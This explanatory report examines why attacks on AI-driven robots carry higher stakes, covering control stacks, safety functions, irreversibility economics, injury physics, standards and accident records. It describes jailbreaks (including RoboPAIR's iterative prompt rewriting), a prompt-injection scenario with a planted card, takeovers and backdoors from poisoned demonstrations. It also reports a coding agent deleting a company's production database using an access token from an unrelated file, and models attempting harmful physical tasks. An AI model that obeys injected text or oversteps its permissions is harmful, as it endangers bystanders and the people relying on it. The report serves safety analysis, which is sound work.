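# How physical action changes the stakes of attacks on AI-driven robots

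## AI-driven robots and the ways to attack them

An AI-driven robot is one in which a language or vision model chooses at least some of the movements. Robot arms, four-legged robots, humanoids and household machines can all be AI-driven. For most of their history, robots followed rules engineers wrote in advance. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) traces the development from 1980s factory arms that repeated fixed paths, through machines that used learning only to recognise objects or locate themselves, to current systems in which a large model interprets a request in ordinary language and plans how to carry it out.

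*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), traces the change through two research systems. SayCan, from 2022, used a language model to choose among things the robot could already do. In RT-2, from 2023, the model itself produced the robot's movements. Companies have since taken such systems onto working production lines. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). General-purpose models not built for robots can control them too. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

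An attack that makes a chatbot produce bad text can make a robot arm move when used on a model that controls one. How far the attack gets depends on the parts between the model and the motor.

### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "bring me the cup" to a household robot. A microphone picks up the words, cameras capture the room, and joint sensors report how the arm is bent. Some robots convert the speech to text first. Others stream the audio straight into the model, an option that *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes for a Google DeepMind model.

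The planner is the model that turns a request into a sequence of the robot's available actions. For the cup request, the sequence might be to go to the counter, find the cup, grasp it, return and hand it over. Ordinary software then translates each step into a form the robot can run. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists the usual forms as a call to one of the robot's built-in functions, a short script, or a basic motor command. In Hansen and Xu's demonstration, which is similar to the cup example, the planner called the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and Spot fetched a popcorn snack in response to a spoken request.

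Grasping a cup is hard to script because cups and their positions vary. Many robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for that step, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for one such VLA, lists the model's inputs as text, images and joint readings, and its output as "robot actions as numerical values".

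Those numbers go to the controller, the fast and usually conventional software that drives the joints or wheels. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting VLA failures, names the proportional-integral-derivative controller as the standard type. This type measures the gap between where a joint is and where it should be, then corrects according to the gap's size, its accumulation over time, and how fast it is changing. The calculation includes no information about cups or people, so a controller will track a harmful target as accurately as a harmless one.

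The last component is the actuator, a motor or other part that turns a command into motion or force. The arm moves, the cameras record the result, and the planner uses the new images to check whether the step worked. If the cup has slipped, the planner can order another try.

### Where the safety functions sit

A safety function is a mechanism, such as a speed limit, an obstacle stop or an emergency stop, that should work regardless of what the planner outputs. It therefore belongs low in the chain. For example, the controller can cap speed or force, and an emergency-stop button can cut power to the motors without using any software.

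Google DeepMind's model card recommends three layers for a robot that uses its VLA: a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Only the last two can be safety functions in the strict sense, though the reasoning model can still prevent accidents. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the company's planner can stop a robot when someone comes too close. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the models' ability to stop work when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A stop that depends on the planner is also of little use once an attacker can steer the planner.

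Researchers have also built checks between the model and the controller. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes several. One, RoboGuard, uses a language model to turn general safety rules into formal logic for the scene at hand, then tests the plan against that logic before the robot moves. Another puts mathematical limits on a VLA's output to keep the arm from hitting things. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) adds three gates, which review the whole task, each action, and each irreversible operation. The gates reduced harm with all six planners tested. But they rely on a model's assessment of the scene, so an attacker who can deceive the planner may also be able to deceive the gates.

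Safety functions low in the chain are hard to manipulate through language, but they respond only to speed, force and distance, not to what an action means. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in an open room and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. An obstacle stop solves part of this problem, but no speed limit would prevent a robot from handing hot coffee to a child, an example Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*.

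### Two common designs

In one design, the planner calls skills from a fixed list. Engineers write or train the skills beforehand ("go to", "grasp", "release"), and the model decides which to use and in what order. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes some early systems of this type, in which the model wrote a small program that called the robot's functions. The list limits an attacker, because a plan that calls a skill the robot lacks will fail. But ordinary skills can still combine to cause harm, as in "grasp the pan", "go to the stairs", "release". The plan exists as words or code before anything moves, so a person or a program can inspect it.

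The other design lets a VLA output the motion itself. Li and colleagues write such a model as a probability distribution, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l). This is the probability of each possible action *a* at time *t*, given everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded so far (*o*) and the instruction (*l*). Images and words enter the same calculation, and either can change what the arm does. Many VLAs also output a "chunk" of several future actions at once, and the robot moves without new images for the short time it takes to carry them out. The output is a string of numbers, so a reader cannot see a bad intention in it as one might in a written plan.

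Developers mostly train VLAs by imitation, adjusting the model until its actions match those in recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, the open model that most published attack studies use, learned from 970,000 episodes. A recording of a successful grasp doesn't show the model when to refuse. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a September 2026 test on real robot arms in which two general-purpose models refused some harmful instructions. The VLA refused none, though it seldom managed to complete them.

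Many humanoids combine the designs. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that makes the plan and passes it to a VLA, which turns it into low-level commands. The Mercedes-Benz trial worked this way, with one model tracking the workflow and another moving the arms and hands. On such a robot, the planner may refuse a request that the VLA alone would have carried out, so it matters a good deal whether an attacker can bypass the planner and reach the VLA.

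### Jailbreak, prompt injection and takeover

In a jailbreak, someone who can already give a model instructions words a request in a way that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a home robot refuses its owner's request to trip a visitor. The owner then says it is a stunt for a film, and the robot puts out its arm.

The refusals come largely from work on chatbots. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in the model card for its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that the planner follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. But good behaviour in text may not carry over when a model controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless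 in text. In the simulation, which the researchers had designed to bring out failures, they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, even though nobody was attacking it.

Jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot in one way, because the model has to produce commands that the machine can run. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues report that many chatbot jailbreaks fail to do this because the resulting plan contains logical errors or functions that do not exist. Attackers have adapted with methods such as RoboPAIR, which automatically rewrites a prompt over several rounds until the robot complies. Jailbreaking a robot is also easier in another way, because a model sometimes refuses in words but issues the harmful command anyway.

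Some models resist jailbreaks much better than others. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of several hundred harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, and 凤凰网科技 reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. An attacker may not need a disguise. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempting plainly harmful tasks with no jailbreak.

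A prompt injection is content that a model reads or hears as data but treats as an instruction. The person who writes it doesn't need permission to give the robot orders. Suppose a guest leaves a card on the kitchen counter telling any robot that reads it to throw the cup away. The owner innocently asks the robot to fetch the cup, but the robot reads the card and puts the cup in the bin. Ma and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of strict isolation between a system's own rules and input from users or surroundings. They use the term more broadly, for any input that overrides the original instructions, including input from the user. The narrower sense distinguishes the guest with the card from the owner with the film story, and the two attacks call for different defences.

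A takeover means gaining control of the robot's software through a security flaw, with or without going through its AI model. The flaw may be in the phone app, the radio link, the maker's server or the robot's operating system. A stranger in another city might use a flaw in the app to log in and drive the robot into the hall, without sending the planner any request it could refuse.

A jailbreak or a prompt injection changes the commands the model sends, but leaves the controller and the safety functions running as before. A takeover can give the intruder direct access to the controller, and perhaps to the speed limits as well if these are set only in software. A button that physically cuts the power would still work. One incident can also combine these attacks, since an intruder who gets in through the app may find it easiest to type requests to the planner, and may then need a jailbreak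 too.

Attackers can also tamper with a model before anyone installs it. Li and colleagues describe how a small share of poisoned demonstrations can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular object or phrase triggers it.

### The argument that robots raise the stakes

Researchers in this field tend to consider all these attacks more serious on a robot than on a chatbot. Jindal and colleagues call the potential for physical harm "direct and immediate". Li and colleagues observe that once a surgical tool has been misapplied, no content filter can correct it. The full argument for this view has five premises.

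1. Some physical harm cannot be undone.
2. Robots can injure bystanders, people nearby who neither control the machine nor agreed to its risks.
3. Robots act faster than people can review what they are about to do.
4. Several kinds of attacker can reach them: the owner, a remote attacker, and a person who leaves a sign, object or sound for the robot to pick up.
5. The number of robots is growing, and many of them share weak points such as a model, a key, a server or an update.

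Conclusion: a successful attack on a robot is worse than the same attack on a chatbot.

The premises depend on one another. Permanent injury and harm to bystanders make a single attack more serious only if nobody stops the robot first, so speed also matters. The range of attackers affects how often attacks happen, and shared weak points affect how many machines one attack reaches. Neither would matter much if robots could cause only minor damage, such as a broken cup.

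"Worse" also needs something to be worse than, and the conclusion depends on three comparisons:

- **A text jailbreak.** The attacker gets words from the model instead of movement. Words can be dangerous too when they are an information hazard, meaning knowledge that helps its holder do harm, such as instructions for a weapon.
- **Teleoperation of the same robot.** This is direct control by a person at a distance. If an attacker could do the same damage with a joystick, the danger lies in the robot's body and its network connection, and the AI model adds only what a human operator could not manage, such as running many robots at once.
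- **Ordinary tools such as a knife or a car.** Someone who means to hurt a person in the same room seldom needs a robot to do it. What counts is uplift, the harm an attacker can do with a tool beyond what the next best available means would allow.

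## Harm done directly and harm that cannot be undone

People who consider robot attacks especially serious often have in mind both that the robot does the harm itself and that nobody can undo it. The two don't always occur together, since some direct harm is easy to undo and a piece of text can also lead to permanent harm.

### Direct harm

Harm is direct when a model's output causes it without another person having to take in the output and respond. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RoboPAIR, uses the example of a bomb. An attack designed for chatbots tends to produce a tutorial, while an attack on a robot has to produce code that the robot will run. The tutorial leads to harm only if someone finds it, decides to follow it, gets the materials and carries out the steps correctly, and that person may give up or fail at any point.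 A motor command doesn't depend on a reader, so once the planner has issued it, the harm follows unless a safety function, a mechanical failure or someone acting quickly prevents it.

Harm is still uncertain when no person has to decide to carry it out, because the robot may fail at the task, as the VLA in the September 2026 test usually did. Removing that decision doesn't make the total harm larger either, because a text can reach any number of readers, and one who is willing to act on it may be enough.

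### Irreversible harm

Harm is irreversible when no later action can restore what the victim lost. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an AI agent has changed. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

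A published weapon recipe fails the last condition because deleting the page doesn't erase the copies or what readers remember. A broken hip fails the first condition because there is no copy of the unbroken hip. A surgeon can replace the joint, but this compensates for the injury without restoring the original hip.

| Case | Direct? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a weapon recipe that a chatbot wrote | No, a reader has to act on it | Yes, nobody can recall the copies |
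| A robot enters a forbidden room | Yes | No, it can leave again |
| A robot knocks a person over and breaks their hip | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot insults its user | No, the words hurt only through the user's reaction | Usually not, the hurt fades |

If the robot in the forbidden room streams video to an outsider, the visit becomes a disclosure, which Waghmare and Sufi point out no backup can undo. The insult is closer to direct harm than the recipe is, because it can hurt the user without the user acting on it.

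Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way and even an afternoon of tennis can't be recovered. It is therefore more useful to ask what restoration would cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on software agents, likewise counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would cost too much.

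A permanent loss may still be a small one. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but few people miss. A kitchen fire can be far more serious, even though builders can replace the kitchen. Permanent harm can also happen slowly. A care robot that leaves one tablet out of a patient's pill box every day could do permanent damage over several weeks, with plenty of time for someone to notice, while a robot can drop a replaceable plate in under a second.

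### Why permanence counts beyond expected damage

Expected damage is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Permanent harm is often larger because it lasts longer, and this calculation already includes that. But economists worked out in the 1970s that an irreversible act has a further drawback, because it removes the chance to use whatever one learns later.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a redwood forest before anyone knew what it was worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, looked at a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

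For example, suppose an office robot receives an order to clear a box of papers off a desk by shredding them. There is a one in five chance that an intruder sent the order, and the owner will know whether it is genuine when they return tomorrow. A clear desk is worth 10 a day. The papers are worthless if the order is genuine, but worth 90 if it is forged, because the owner then needs them on the desk tomorrow.

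| Plan | Today | Tomorrow, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the papers on both days, whatever the owner learns | 0 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 | 18 |
| Wait, then keep or shred | 0 | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 | 26 |

If the only options are to shred the papers or keep them, with no chance to reconsider, shredding is worth 20 and keeping is worth 18. These values already include the expected loss of the papers. Waiting is worth 26, which is 6 more than shredding. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, takes its title from the term for this gain.

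Suppose the robot carries the box to the cellar instead, and the owner can have it brought back for free. Clearing the desk today is worth 10 today plus the same 26 tomorrow, or 36 in total, while waiting is still worth only 26. The owner learns the same thing tomorrow in both versions, but can still act on it if the box is in the cellar, so waiting only loses a day of desk space.

The example can also show degrees of irreversibility. If bringing the box back costs 50, clearing the desk today is as good as waiting. If it costs 80 or more, the box is not worth fetching, so the cellar is no better than the shredder.

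Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let *K* be tomorrow's value of keeping the papers and *S* tomorrow's value of having shredded them. Then

E[max(*K*, *S*)] ≥ max(E[*K*], E[*S*]),

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The left side is the value of choosing after learning the facts (26 here), and the right side is the value of choosing on averages alone (18). The left side is never smaller, and the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It does depend on learning. If the owner would know no more tomorrow than today, waiting would be worth only 18, and shredding at once would be the better choice.

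A laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) strongly supported Henry's theoretical result that people who expect to learn more before their next choice commit themselves less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to move benefits from one period to another.

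This argument applies to the people who decide what a robot may do without asking, since an attacker has no reason to wait for information. It gives them a reason to require confirmation for irreversible actions in particular, whenever somebody could soon find out whether an order is genuine. One of the gates in LEASH requires confirmation for such actions.

Waiting isn't always the cautious choice, however. Sunstein stresses that either option in a decision can lead to irreversible losses. If someone having an asthma attack sends a robot to fetch an inhaler, a pause to confirm the order could be fatal.

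Sunstein describes a second reason to care about permanence, unrelated to information. Some losses are different in kind from money, so a payment doesn't replace them even when everyone agrees on the amount. The papers in the example could plausibly be priced at 90. A court can put a price on a hip too, but few people would regard the money as an equivalent.

### Software agents also act

The strongest objection to the premise is that an AI system can do direct and permanent harm without a body. A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, run programs or make payments. Its actions also take effect without anyone having to read its output and act on it, and some of them are permanent. If this objection is right, the important distinction is between models that talk and models that act, and robots are one kind of model that acts.

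In one well-documented case, an AI coding agent deleted a database at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

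A single command erased the live database and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the agent could have made it send the same command. The deletion was as direct as any movement of a robot arm, so the objection is right about directness.

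The claim about irreversibility also has a good deal of support. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that software agents can call on a five-level scale, from actions that only read data to actions that nobody can take back, such as sending content to outsiders. They put 115 tools, about a fifth, in the irreversible class. These draft ratings may be too low. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, 67 went up and 6 went down. Researchers have also done little to build ways of undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

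The usual reply is that people can back up data but not bodies. The PocketOS case also illustrates this. According to Railway employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company recovered the whole database because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The loss had looked permanent, but it amounted to a few very bad days. Railway then changed its system so that customers can reverse any deletion for 48 hours.

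A robot's maker can sometimes make the robot's actions on objects reversible, by having it put things in the cellar instead of the shredder. The maker can also add a safety function to prevent injuries such as a broken hip, but can't undo an injury by updating the robot afterwards.

The reply has limits, though, because people don't always back up data that they could. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, and the editors had to cut the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

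Restoring a backup can do damage of its own. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that someone else had edited after the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved copy recovered the original text but erased the other person's work.

Backups don't help once an agent has leaked secrets or sent money away. An agent can't undo sending medical records to a stranger or making an irrevocable payment. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes a trading bot that received a plea for a small donation and transferred its entire holding of tokens, worth $441,000. The recipient could return the money, but the sender can't reverse the transfer.

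Software can also injure people indirectly. If an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records, a nurse who doesn't know they are missing may give a patient the wrong drug. The protection a human reader normally provides is mostly missing here, because the nurse has no reason to stop.

Much of what a robot can break is replaceable, including cups, windows and usually the robot itself. The contrast between data and bodies therefore applies only to some of the harm robots can do, namely lasting injury and death, and similarly the loss of one-of-a-kind objects such as paintings. A robot too weak to injure anyone may pose less risk of permanent harm than a software agent with access to a company's secrets and bank account.

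## How badly different robots can injure people

How badly a robot can injure someone depends on its mass, speed and joint strength, what it is holding, and who is nearby. A robot vacuum weighs about as much as a cat, while a large factory arm weighs over a tonne, so the same attack can cause much worse injuries with the arm than with the vacuum.

### Mass, speed and strength

A moving robot carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times its speed squared, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A 35 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s carries ½ × 35 × 1.5², or about 39 joules (J). If the same robot falls over and its centre of mass drops 0.7 m, the fall releases 35 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 240 J. This is about six times as much energy, although the floor may absorb most of it.

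Falls also complicate emergency stops. A factory arm with brakes holds its position when it loses power, but a standing humanoid may topple onto the person who pressed the button. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5, which can repeatedly lift about 23 kg, moves away, stops or sits down when its sensors detect a person, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. This partly addresses the problem, because a robot that is already sitting has less far to fall.

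The table below compares six kinds of robot. Unitree (2025) lists the mass, speed and torque of its G1, a humanoid about as tall as an eight-year-old, and Robots Asia's *Unitree G1 Humanoid* gives the load the G1's arms can hold. 1X lists the figures for NEO, its humanoid for homes. The other rows are round numbers for a typical machine of each type. A collaborative arm is designed to work beside people without a cage.

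| Robot | Mass | Top speed | Highest joint torque | Payload | Kinetic energy at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | – | None | 0.2 J |
| Small quadruped | 15 kg | 3.5 m/s | 45 N·m | 8 kg | 92 J |
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 120 N·m | 2–3 kg per arm | 70 J |
| 1X NEO | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s running, 1.4 m/s walking | – | 8 kg per arm | 580 J running, 29 J walking |
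| Collaborative arm | 30 kg | 1 m/s at the tool | 300 N·m | 12 kg | 6 J in the payload alone |
| Large industrial arm | 1,100 kg | 2 m/s at the tool | 5,000 N·m | 200 kg | 400 J in the payload alone |

These are the hardware's maximums. A robot's software may keep it well below them, unless an intruder who takes over the robot can raise the software limits.

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Dividing it by the distance from the joint gives the force at that point. A joint with 120 N·m of torque can push with 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40 kg load, at a point 30 cm away. At 3 cm, where a finger might get caught, the same joint could in principle exert 4,000 newtons. This is why makers try to close the gaps around joints, and 1X says its NEO robot has no pinch points.

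Even small humanoids need strong leg joints, because their legs have to catch the whole body when it stumbles. The Booster T1 weighs only about 30 kg, but UNAM, a Mexican university that uses it for research, lists its peak torque as 130 N·m. Arms are often much weaker. The G1 can kick hard, but its arm can hold only about the weight of a full kettle.

### From energy to injury

When a robot hits someone, the person's body usually has to stop only part of the robot's mass. Engineers call this part the effective mass. It may be little more than the hand and forearm if an arm is swinging loosely, or most of the robot if it falls stiffly.

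A light part can still hit hard if it moves fast. 1X lists a top speed of 8 m/s for NEO's hands. If a hand had an effective mass of 1 kg, it would have 32 J of kinetic energy at that speed, slightly more than the whole robot has at a walk. 1X uses a soft body and light, tendon-driven limbs to reduce the danger. It also reports that NEO's head injury criterion is below 250. Car-safety engineers calculate this score from how sharply a blow accelerates the head and for how long. US crash rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old dummy. A low score is reassuring about blows to the head, but it doesn't cover crushed fingers or cuts.

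Someone standing in the open moves backwards when a robot hits them, which absorbs some of the energy. Someone against a wall can't move back, and the robot may keep pushing. Engineers call this clamping. Clamping can injure a person at very low speed, because the force comes from the robot's motors and not from its momentum.

Injury also depends on the area of contact. A 100 N push from a palm with an area of 10 cm² produces a pressure of 10 N/cm². The same push through a knife tip with an area of 1 mm² produces 10,000 N/cm². A force limit that makes an empty hand safe may therefore be far too high for a hand holding a knife.

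### Contact limits and safety standards

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with contact limits for collaborative robots. It sets a maximum pressure for each of 29 points on the body and a maximum force for each body region. The limits draw on tests in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For clamping, the maximum force is 140 N on the chest or hand and 110 N on the abdomen, and the maximum pressure ranges from about 110 to 300 N/cm² depending on the point. For a brief blow that leaves the person free to recoil, the limits are twice as high, but the specification doesn't permit brief blows to the head.

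It also provides a simple model for turning these limits into speeds, which treats the body part as a spring. If the robot's effective mass is *m*ᵣ and the body part's is *m*ₕ, the collision behaves like one involving a single mass

μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ),

and the peak force is *F* = *v*√(μ*k*), where *v* is the speed and *k* the stiffness of the body part. For the chest, the specification uses 40 kg and 25,000 N/m.

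If the 35 kg humanoid walks into an adult's chest at 1.5 m/s and behaves as one rigid block, μ is about 18.7 kg, and only 21 J of the robot's 39 J of kinetic energy goes into compressing the chest. The peak force is about 1,020 N, well above the 280 N limit for a brief blow. The robot would have to slow to about 0.4 m/s to stay within that limit. If the person's back is against a wall, all 39 J could go into the chest.

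A real humanoid bends at the joints, so the true force would be lower. Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily mean injury, because the limits mark where pain begins, which is well before bones break. But the tests involved healthy adults, so they give little guidance about a toddler or someone with brittle bones.

ISO has since moved such rules into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the new edition brings in safety requirements for collaborative applications. The edition came out in 2025 after nearly eight years of work and is the first major revision since 2011. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* adds that it makes explicit the requirements for functional safety, which concerns how reliably the parts that slow or stop a robot must work.

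Standards for home and legged robots are less settled. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots. As of June 2026, ISO had a replacement in its final approval stage. The replacement extends to service robots in personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill a gap in the standards for legged robots in industry. In the proposal for it, ISO noted that ISO 10218 did not address the risks of robots that move around, and that the standard for driverless trucks left out machines that have to balance. In June 2026 the new standard was still a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text. ISO limits its scope to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a kitchen or at a fairground. It also leaves out robots that a person steers entirely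 by remote control.

Research on humanoid safety has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

### Accidents so far

Robots have injured and killed people for decades, but in accidents rather than attacks. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched federal records and found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and at least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Layne thinks the true total is higher, because the search depended on words such as "robot" appearing in short descriptions.

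The first known death caused by a robot in the US happened at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that fetched parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for half an hour.

Most injuries are much less serious. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than medical treatment and a week off work. One worker died. About 7% of the claims involved permanent disability, with six workers never able to work again and 70 partially disabled. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, rather than for being struck by a robot. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which Suresh and colleagues think may be partly due to better safety standards.

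The type of robot also affects the type of injury. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 severe accidents reported to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

These figures are a limited guide to attacks. Most of the machines that killed people were conventional industrial robots, with no language or vision model choosing their movements. None of the studies measured how many hours people spent near each type of robot, so they can't show which type is most dangerous per hour. Accidents also depend on a fault occurring while someone happens to be within reach, whereas an attacker can wait until someone is.

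There is much less evidence about humanoids used around the public. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that no clear barriers separated it from the children. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* adds that she criticised the staff for reacting slowly. Nobody has established why the kick hit him, or whether an AI model or a human operator was controlling the robot. In another martial-arts show, a G1 fell and gave a man a bloody nose, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which cites Futurism.

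A lawsuit contains much more serious claims about a stronger machine. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about its humanoids. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 a robot hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator's steel door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

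Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. The numbers therefore come from one side of a dispute. Even if they are accurate, they show how hard the robot can hit, not how likely it is to hit anyone.

### Bystanders and consent

The boy in Xinjiang was a bystander because he neither controlled the robot nor agreed to its risks. A delivery driver who meets a household robot at the door is one too. So, clearly, is a baby in a home with a robot, even though the baby's parents chose it. A factory worker is a less clear case. The worker has accepted some risk in return for wages, and usually gets training and a way to stop the machine, but may have had little real choice about the job.

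Consent matters morally because people who accept a risk can first decide whether the benefit is worth it to them. They can also take precautions, or change their minds and leave. A bystander often has none of these chances and may not even know the robot is there. Consent also matters for fairness, because a visitor is exposed to the danger without sharing the owner's benefit of a clean floor.

A risk can be acceptable even if the people exposed to it haven't consented, because ordinary life would be impossible if every small risk needed everyone's permission. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and most people accept this if the risk is low, the driver takes care and the benefits are widely shared. The same reasoning could justify a well-guarded robot in a shop. It is much harder to apply to an attack, where someone creates the danger on purpose and the person in danger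 gets nothing in return.

Someone who buys a robot accepts that it may sometimes drop a plate or bump into a chair, but has hardly agreed to let a stranger attack them with it, any more than a visitor has.

The victim's lack of consent does not sharply distinguish robots from chatbots, since a stranger poisoned with a chatbot's recipe didn't consent either. But a robot changes who is within reach, because anyone who walks into the room is exposed to whatever it does next.

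### Harm without a blow

A robot can also injure someone without hitting them, and its own kinetic energy is then a poor measure of the danger.

In the simplest case, the robot uses a tool. A G1's arm can hold 2 to 3 kg, enough for a knife, a hot pan or a kettle. A litre of water at 90°C gives off about 220,000 J as it cools to body temperature, nearly a thousand times the energy of the falling humanoid. A small fraction of that heat can severely burn skin, and the robot can spill the water while moving slowly. If a robot turns on a stove and leaves a cloth beside it, a fire can start after the robot has left the room.

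A robot can also do harm by being in the wrong place. A 35 kg machine lying across a doorway is usually a nuisance, but during a fire it could trap someone too weak to climb over it or drag it away.

A robot can do just as much harm by taking something away. If it moves a walking frame out of reach, the person who needs the frame may try to cross the room without it and fall. A 60 kg person whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m in a fall releases about 410 J, more than the toppling humanoid does. This energy comes from the person's own weight, so the robot only needs to be strong enough to move a light metal frame.

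Speed and force limits don't prevent harm that a robot can cause with slow, gentle movements, such as handing hot coffee to a child.

### Are most consumer robots too weak to matter?

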